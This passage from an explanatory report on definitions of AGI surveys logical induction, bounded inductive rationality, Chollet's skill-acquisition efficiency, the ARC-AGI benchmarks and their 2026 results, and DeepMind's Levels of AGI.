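A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day so that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from its mistakes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved that such a program exists. The compression definition requires a system to find every pattern that its compute allows. Logical induction has a similar requirement for mathematical facts, but it is supported by theorems.

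Garrabrant and colleagues were looking for a standard of good reasoning under limited computation, and think they have captured "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts. They did not offer logical induction as a definition of AGI. They collected 17 properties that a reasoner about logical facts might ideally have and designed their program to have two of them: a computer can run it, and no fast strategy can exploit it. They then proved that ten of the others follow.

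### Unfinished calculations

Probability theory handles uncertainty about an unseen coin toss well, but not uncertainty about an unfinished calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

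The usual argument for obeying these laws is that a bookmaker can design bets that are certain to take money from anyone who breaks them. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from anyone who hasn't, so only a reasoner who knows all of mathematics is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited time to calculate.

### How the market works

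The set-up is an imaginary stock market with three parts:

- Prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent.
- Proofs. A slow process publishes more theorems each day. Any assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that fits the theorems so far, by simple logic, is a plausible world.
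- Traders. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at the reasoner's prices. On day $n$ it has an amount of time polynomial in $n$ to work out its strategy.

Let $V_n(W)$ be the value of a trader's cash and shares on day $n$ if $W$ is the real world. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days,

$$\inf V_n(W) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup V_n(W) = \infty.$$

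A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 11, the trader has risked $5 by then. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

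A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices, without knowing which sentences are true. If it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once a proof shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which prevents a paradox. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Continuity guarantees a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

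### Building the reasoner

The program goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one more each day. It gives each trader many separate budgets and combines all the trades into those of a single "trading firm". The trades of trader number $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars get the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The firm's total losses can never exceed

$$\sum_{k} \sum_{b} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2$$

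dollars. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and loses at most $2 on the rest.

The program then searches for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing that day, whatever turns out to be true. It keeps these gains small enough that their total stays bounded, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

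### Patterns that deduction has not reached

The main theorem about patterns concerns a list of true, provable sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that some program can write out in polynomial time. The sentences themselves may be extremely hard to prove. If $P_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for a particular input $n$ is to run the program, which takes longer as $n$ grows. But the sentences "on input $n$, the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down. From some day on, a logical inductor gives each new sentence a probability close to 1, perhaps millions of years before the program would finish.

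The proof uses a trader that holds at most one unproved share at a time, so its risk stays below $1. Whenever it holds no unproved share and the price of the day's sentence is below 95 cents, it buys a share, which earns it at least 5 cents when the sentence is proved. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profit. The price must therefore stay at 95 cents or above from some day on, and the same argument works for any other price below $1.

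Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, a rigorous mathematician, learning to trust the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before proving it.

### A distant digit of π

Some truths follow no pattern that a fast program can use. For example, let the sentence on day $n$ be "the digit of π at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. In its usual form, this function gives position 61 on day 3 and a number too long to write out on day 4. The position has to grow quickly because a trader has enough time on day $n$ to calculate the $n$th digit of π.

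Each of these sentences is either true or false, but we know of no shortcut for finding out which. If no fast method can pick out a group of them in which 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 10 cents.

Suppose the reasoner priced these sentences at 7 cents instead. A trader that bought 1,000 shares over time would pay $70 and collect about $100. At 13 cents, the trader could profit by selling. A logical inductor can't keep making either mistake, so the price settles near 1/10 and stays there until the reasoner can work out the digit. Then it moves to 0 or 1.

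The discovery standard likewise treats a secure generator's output as random so long as no fast method can do better.

### Guarantees only in the long run

The theorems describe what happens eventually, and a logical inductor can be wrong about anything for any finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes all its prices on the 23rd day, for example by setting them to zero. The same holds for any finite number of days. No finite test can therefore establish whether a system meets the criterion, because any finite record is compatible with both meeting it and failing it.

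No program can calculate in general how long the reasoner will take, either. Suppose one could compute, for any provable sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence stays above that price. To find out whether a given sentence is provable, one could search for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price is ever too low after a computed day. Eventually one would find either a proof or a price that is too low, and the latter would show that the sentence is unprovable. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so the program cannot exist.

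The reasoner finds patterns by going through every fast trader in turn, so its running time is "abysmal", in Garrabrant and colleagues' word. They say the reasoner is not meant for practical use and compare it with Solomonoff induction, another theoretical ideal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory neither sets an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited compute can do nor gives a useful estimate of how much compute a given task needs. A definition of AGI relative to a resource budget would need both the limit and the estimate.

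The theory can cover more than mathematics, since the sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by the same researchers, claims that logical inductors can learn from observations in general, given enough time to think. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs. It does not choose actions, and it cannot decide to concentrate on one question, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

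### From beliefs to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to an agent that makes one decision after another. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of the traders. Each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

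- It must not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- It must have grounds for rejecting a hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it by following its advice, and the results have to fall further and further short of the promises.

For the second condition, the record of a hypothesis after $T$ rounds is

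$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

where $M$ is the set of rounds in which the agent tested it, $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ is the promise. If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, its record over those rejections must go to minus infinity.

In one example, the agent can take a known payment or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Suppose the known payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimate in each round must be at least the known payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays more than that on average, so the agent's estimates must approach at least 0.5 in every round.

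The estimates now average at least 0.55, and since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much. Always taking the payment earns 0.45 on average, and always betting earns 0.5. To earn 0.55, the agent must bet when the payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.6, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so those that overestimate their rewards run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it gets further chances, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round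 shrinks towards zero.

The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, unlike AIXItl's. This result ignores constant factors, so it does not give the running time on a real machine.

The theory also handles problems in which rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that could foresee its own choice would always have a reason to make the other one, which is a contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that it gets no reward whenever it chooses the second option, and it chooses the first in almost every round.

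Designers can rarely find a bounded-optimal program. Oesterheld and colleagues can build their agent for a very broad range of problems, but it behaves sensibly only in the long run. They say no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet.

The theory has a more serious gap as a standard for general intelligence, because it covers only the reward in the current round. An agent could meet the standard without ever ordering spare parts for next month's production. The theory also assumes the agent can safely keep testing doubtful advice, which is a poor assumption if one bad test could destroy the agent.

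### Should internals matter?

Logical induction belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and agents. In September 2025, a LessWrong discussion under Zvi's (2025) post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* raised the question of whether AGI should mean a system that such theory describes exactly, or any system with the right capabilities. Thane Ruthenis agreed that progress was rapid but denied that it was progress towards AGI. Ruthenis wrote that whatever algorithms language models run, "those are not the algorithms of a general intelligence".

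Ruthenis's best argument starts from an infinitely large flowchart that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. With unlimited compute, it would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but it would only be looking up answers. Any finite version is an approximation that gets worse as it shrinks. A flowchart covering every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would need about $10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

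Ruthenis saw the same weakness in Cyc, a project that spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years on entering some 30 million facts and rules by hand. In this view, deep learning repeats the approach on a larger scale, although training does the encoding far more efficiently. A big enough approximation could still wipe out humanity. Ruthenis doubted that language models would get that far with the available compute, but did not rule it out.

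Ruthenis argued that the distinction matters because it affects predictions. Theorems about agents would describe an exact AGI in every situation, but an approximation only in some. An approximation might be very good at some problems and very bad at others, depending on its training data, and might need far more compute or fail to open up new fields by itself. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong if they expect a model to improve the way a person does.

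The commenter niplav asked why anyone would define AGI by its internals. People on LessWrong discuss AGI because it could transform the future or end human life, and a system that does either has the same effects whatever algorithm it runs. niplav also doubted that there is one correct algorithm to approximate. There may be many ways of thinking that differ along many dimensions, some of which people group as "generality". As evidence, niplav cited the no-free-lunch theorems and the messiness of neural networks, and added that even an ideal Solomonoff predictor's beliefs would probably look messy.

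The no-free-lunch theorems are weak support for this, because they leave open whether one algorithm is best for the tasks that actually arise. Logical induction offers better support, because even this ideal is a family of algorithms. Allowing only linear-time traders, or listing the traders in a different order, produces a different reasoner. Ruthenis could reply that the theorems about logical induction hold for every reasoner that polynomial-time traders can't exploit, which is the kind of shared property an exact AGI would need.

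niplav's own suggestion for a sufficient condition was software that could cause human extinction even if people tried to stop it. Another commenter objected that a flight-control program steering an asteroid into the Earth might qualify. Capability at one terrible task isn't generality, so a functional definition still needs a broad task distribution.

A definition by internals has the opposite problem, because it requires no particular level of ability. According to the LessWrong comment *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, nearly everyone has the algorithm for general intelligence, but the brain's limited compute limits what it can do. On a small enough computer, an exact AGI could be less capable than a large approximation.

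The theory also gives an observer no way to recognise an exact AGI. The logical induction criterion concerns only a reasoner's prices, not how it produces them, and no finite record of prices can settle whether the reasoner meets the criterion. Ruthenis's flowchart suggests another test: reduce a system's compute and see how quickly it gets worse. But the logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed meets the ideal exactly and would still do very badly with any realistic amount of compute, so a poor result would not prove that a system was only an approximation.

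## Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns new skills

Skill-acquisition efficiency measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed it as a definition of intelligence and published a set of puzzles for testing it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to compare real systems with one another and with people, whereas no finite test can establish that a system is a logical inductor.

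### How developers buy skill

A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. We cannot infer the same about a chess computer, since its programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by providing unlimited training data. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the system could handle one they had not prepared it for.

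Chollet uses this definition to explain the AI effect. The intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it. The only task that can demonstrate a machine's intelligence is therefore learning a broad range of new skills.

Chollet takes that range from people, whose minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They handle two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet concludes that intelligence is a matter of degree within some scope of tasks, and that AGI research should use the human scope. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale.

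### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to the program it produces. The learner practises a task and then outputs this "skill program", which carries out the task without further help. For example, a training algorithm is a learner, and the trained network that plays one game is a skill program.

Let $s$ be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and $K(s)$ its Kolmogorov complexity. $K(s \mid x)$ is the number of bits still needed to produce $s$ when $x$ is available for free. The formula uses three quantities, each a fraction of $K(s)$:

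- Priors, $P$: the share of the solution that the learner's starting state $L_0$ already supplies. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task adds almost nothing.

$$P = \frac{K(s) - K(s \mid L_0)}{K(s)}$$

- Experience, $E$: the relevant new information that practice offers, added up over all steps. $L_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives. If the learner fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time it appears.

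$$E = \frac{1}{K(s)} \sum_t \big[K(s \mid L_t) - K(s \mid L_t, d_t)\big]$$

- Generalisation difficulty, $G$: the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting state and $q$, the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly.

$$G = \frac{K(s \mid q, L_0)}{K(s)}$$

In slightly shortened notation, the learner's intelligence is then

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{Avg}} \left[\omega\,\theta \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P + E}\right].$$

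Here $\theta$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and $\omega$ is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice $C$ that brings the learner to that level and weights each by its probability $p_C$, so a learner that succeeds only half the time loses half its score.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these quantities. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest programs that fit these points labels everything above zero "true". The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Like Bennett, Chollet denies that the shortest account of past data is always the best preparation for the future.

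### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners reach the required skill every time, and the value of doing so is 1. Learner A starts with 200 relevant bits and absorbs the other 800 the first time it sees them. Learner B starts with 800 and has to see the remaining 200 three times to absorb them.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
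| Priors, $P$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Experience, $E$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bits missing given the starting state and the simplest practice program | 500 | 100 |
| Generalisation difficulty, $G$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score, $G/(P+E)$ | 0.50 | 0.07 |

A scores seven times as high, although both end up equally good at the task. B's slow learning explains only part of the gap, since its score would have risen to just 0.1 even if it had learned everything at first sight. Most of the difference comes from $G$, because a learner that starts close to the solution has little generalising left to do, and one that already contains the whole solution scores zero.

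An employer who wants only this task done has no reason to prefer A. Chollet's measure is meant to predict how well a system will do when the task changes, and B's 800 built-in bits may then be useless.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it contains Kolmogorov complexities. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge, fixing a set of tasks and a level of skill they can all achieve, and seeing which system needs the least experience to reach that level.

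### Information counts, compute does not

The formula doesn't account for computation. Two learners that work out the same rule from the same three examples get the same score, even if one needs a second of computing and the other needs a year. Chollet lists other kinds of efficiency that could be added, for instance as penalties: the compute used by the learner, the compute used by the finished skill program, and the time, energy and risk involved. He left them out because he considered information the most useful resource to measure for advancing research at the time.

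Chollet remarks that efficiency with information often goes along with efficiency in energy and risk. An animal that learns from one encounter with a snake avoids the danger of a second. The link is weaker for computers, because a program can make up for a lack of examples by searching through more candidate rules, as Achille and Soatto's "savants" do.

Legg and Hutter's example of the clever rat does not count against Chollet's definition, because the formula leaves out compute.

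### ARC-AGI-1 and the price of a high score

Chollet's set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle illustrates its rule with a few pairs of input and output grids (3.3 on average). The solver has to construct the missing output grid, including its size, with every cell correct. The original rules allowed three attempts.

The puzzles are designed to hold the terms of the formula steady. Experience is limited to the few examples in each puzzle. The only prior knowledge required is "Core Knowledge", a set of assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry that some psychologists think people are born with. Every puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the 1,000 were private, so developers could not prepare for those. The score is the share of puzzles solved. It approximates skill-acquisition efficiency only if these controls work,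 and none of them limits compute.

Early entrants took advantage of this. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights for each puzzle it is given. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much compute.

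Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned only from ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It had far less information and less compute than o3. By Chollet's formula, it might be the more intelligent of the two, but nobody can calculate either system's score.

ARC Prize now plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* justifies this by saying that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The cost axis adds a resource that Chollet's 2019 formula left out, although a price in dollars also reflects the seller's profit margin.

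Plotting score and cost separately avoids the problem with dividing one by the other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system without neural networks that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They say this is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading competition entries of 2025. Its score per dollar would be thousands of times higher than that of the year's winner, even though the winner solved 24 per cent.

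### ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but uses rules with several interacting steps. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 24 per cent.

A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Entries had to run offline on fixed hardware. Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards. It used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder had to compress to fit.

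The competition is therefore a resource-bounded test, but its cap applies only to solving the tasks. It does not limit the data and compute used to train the language model beforehand, just as the chess program could study without limit before a timed game.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. It can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to find out what these actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

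The designers tried to make practice useless by making the games different from one another. Under their compression test, two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that data, time, compute and risk are all resources, and makes the "opinionated decision" to replace them with one number, the count of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, it scores

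$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model do not count as actions. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 per cent for the level. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total.

Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. A system that completes four of the five levels at the human baseline and fails the last scores 67 per cent, while one that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent.

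Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. On this basis, it says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which does not mean that a typical person scores 100 per cent. The baseline for a level is the median among players who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

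### GPT-6 Astra's result

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the declarations of AGI in September, came close to a perfect score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the 55 private games for commercial models. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories. OpenAI's models can run with different amounts of reasoning, so ARC Prize tested each level of effort:

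| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. In the adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

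Even the lower score is probably above an average person's. OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for people comes from the public games, and the private games are harder for both people and machines.

Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, though a model's price also covers hardware and profit. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". In these games, Astra meets the efficiency part of that definition if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured in cost.

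Other models have since caught up. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. In the Standard harness, however, Faisal reports a higher score for Fable 5.2 (81.2 per cent) than for GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3).

### Memory, knowledge and the harness

A harness can change a model's score by giving it more memory or by giving it knowledge that the harness's designers worked out. Knowledge about the task belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, which has no term for memory.

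The Provider Adapter mainly adds memory. OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 in July. The official harness at the time dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, and deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

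According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard one.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and would surely have done worse if they had kept only a few notes between moves. The adapter's features also support long conversations in general and contain no advice about ARC's games. The Standard harness instead measures how well a model copes with a tighter memory budget, and Astra's scores on it depend heavily on how much it reasons.

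Results from harnesses built for the games are harder to interpret. One harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game but left it at 0 in another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness called Schema, which makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, about seven times its official result.

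Schema's method is general and resembles what a scientist does. But the people who chose the method knew what kind of test it was for, so they deserve part of the credit. The foundation excludes public games from its official leaderboard for a related reason. It has released a harness that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human solutions.

### Practising for the format

In his 2019 paper, Chollet says that a good intelligence test should be a game that nobody can practise in advance. It has since become possible to practise for ARC-AGI-1 and 2. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, a private one may contain little that is new to the model, even if nobody has leaked it.

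The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour scheme. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but not how much its score depended on that exposure.

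More recent results also suggest that skill at the grid puzzles does not carry over reliably to other tasks. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which uses these puzzles, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. The gap could come from practice on grid puzzles, or from the games testing exploration and planning as well as finding rules.

The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 harder to practise for by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. Developers could still train on thousands of imitation games, and outside testers have no sure way to detect this. The rise from 7.78 to 99.9 per cent within two months is consistent with either a real advance in learning or targeted training.

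Some evidence supports the more favourable reading. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6, which scored so poorly in the official harness, beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, so the model may have known the original well. Astra's notes also show it working out rules as it plays, using an algebraic shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. Training on similar games could have taught it to do this, but it would still have had to discover the rules of each private game.

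### Prior knowledge that nobody can measure

Chollet's definition divides by all the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Nobody knows how much that is for a model trained on much of the Internet. Its training data may include thousands of descriptions of mazes, locks and patrolling guards, and each could shorten the search for a game's rules.

Chollet anticipated the difficulty in the 2019 paper. He calls measuring prior knowledge in full "generally impractical" and says that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Taken literally, this rule disqualifies every large language model, including those whose progress ARC Prize tracks with the tests.

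A defender can point out that the formula counts only relevant knowledge against a system. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so most of what a model has read should be of little use. Human testers also had prior experience, and many had presumably played video games. Still, the action count measures only experience within the game, leaving out both the player's past and the model's training.

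Systems trained from scratch fit the definition more closely, because their developers know exactly what went into them. CompressARC learned from one puzzle at a time. Vakde's network, trained only on ARC puzzles, solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. These scores are far below those of large pretrained models, but they are easier to interpret as evidence of learning from little information.

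### From 135 games to any skill

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be proof of AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, which it calls meaningful progress towards generalisation while "not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing changes while the player thinks. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a person can acquire, including skills unlike these games, such as running a laboratory or settling a labour dispute.

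Astra's score is good evidence that, with its reasoning preserved, it can learn unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer moves than most people who finish them. No model could do this in the spring. The score does not establish how efficiently Astra used its prior knowledge, which is what Chollet's formula measures.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and current models find hard, and calls this difference the "residual gap". A low score can therefore show that a system is not yet AGI by ARC Prize's definition, but a perfect score does not show that it is, because other gaps may remain. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. If most people fail that test too, a low score will no longer show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

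## Definitions that compare a system with human abilities

Many functional definitions use the range of human mental abilities as their task distribution and the performance of some group of people as their threshold. ARC Prize compares how well systems and people learn unfamiliar puzzles and games. Broader proposals add abilities such as memory, language, perception and social judgement, but most don't account for how much data or compute a system needed to acquire them.

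### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI systems into a grid called "Levels of AGI". One axis is a system's performance compared with people's. The other is its generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
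|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

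The last column gives their judgement in September 2023. They thought that ChatGPT and similar models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level. A 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and kept the general systems at the same levels.

A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be far better at some. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most earlier ideas of AGI. Agüera y Arcas claimed that early language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging level.

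The percentiles above Level 1 refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose that 100 people in a sample of 1,000 can write Portuguese, and a system writes it better than 40 of them. The system is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, just short of Competent. In the whole sample, it writes Portuguese better than 940 people, which puts it at the 94th percentile.

This comparison group sets a very high standard for breadth. Hardly anyone is as good as the median translator at translating, the median accountant at accounting and the median chemist at chemistry. If the task list includes many such skills, no individual would count as a Competent AGI.

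Morris and colleagues do not provide a task list, and they hesitate to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people have gaps too. They also say that one can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold below 100 per cent. If a system may fail 5 per cent of the tasks, a few failures do not rule it out unless they make up more than 5 per cent of the list.

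The grid also has only two columns for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in five steps, by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Ten cognitive faculties

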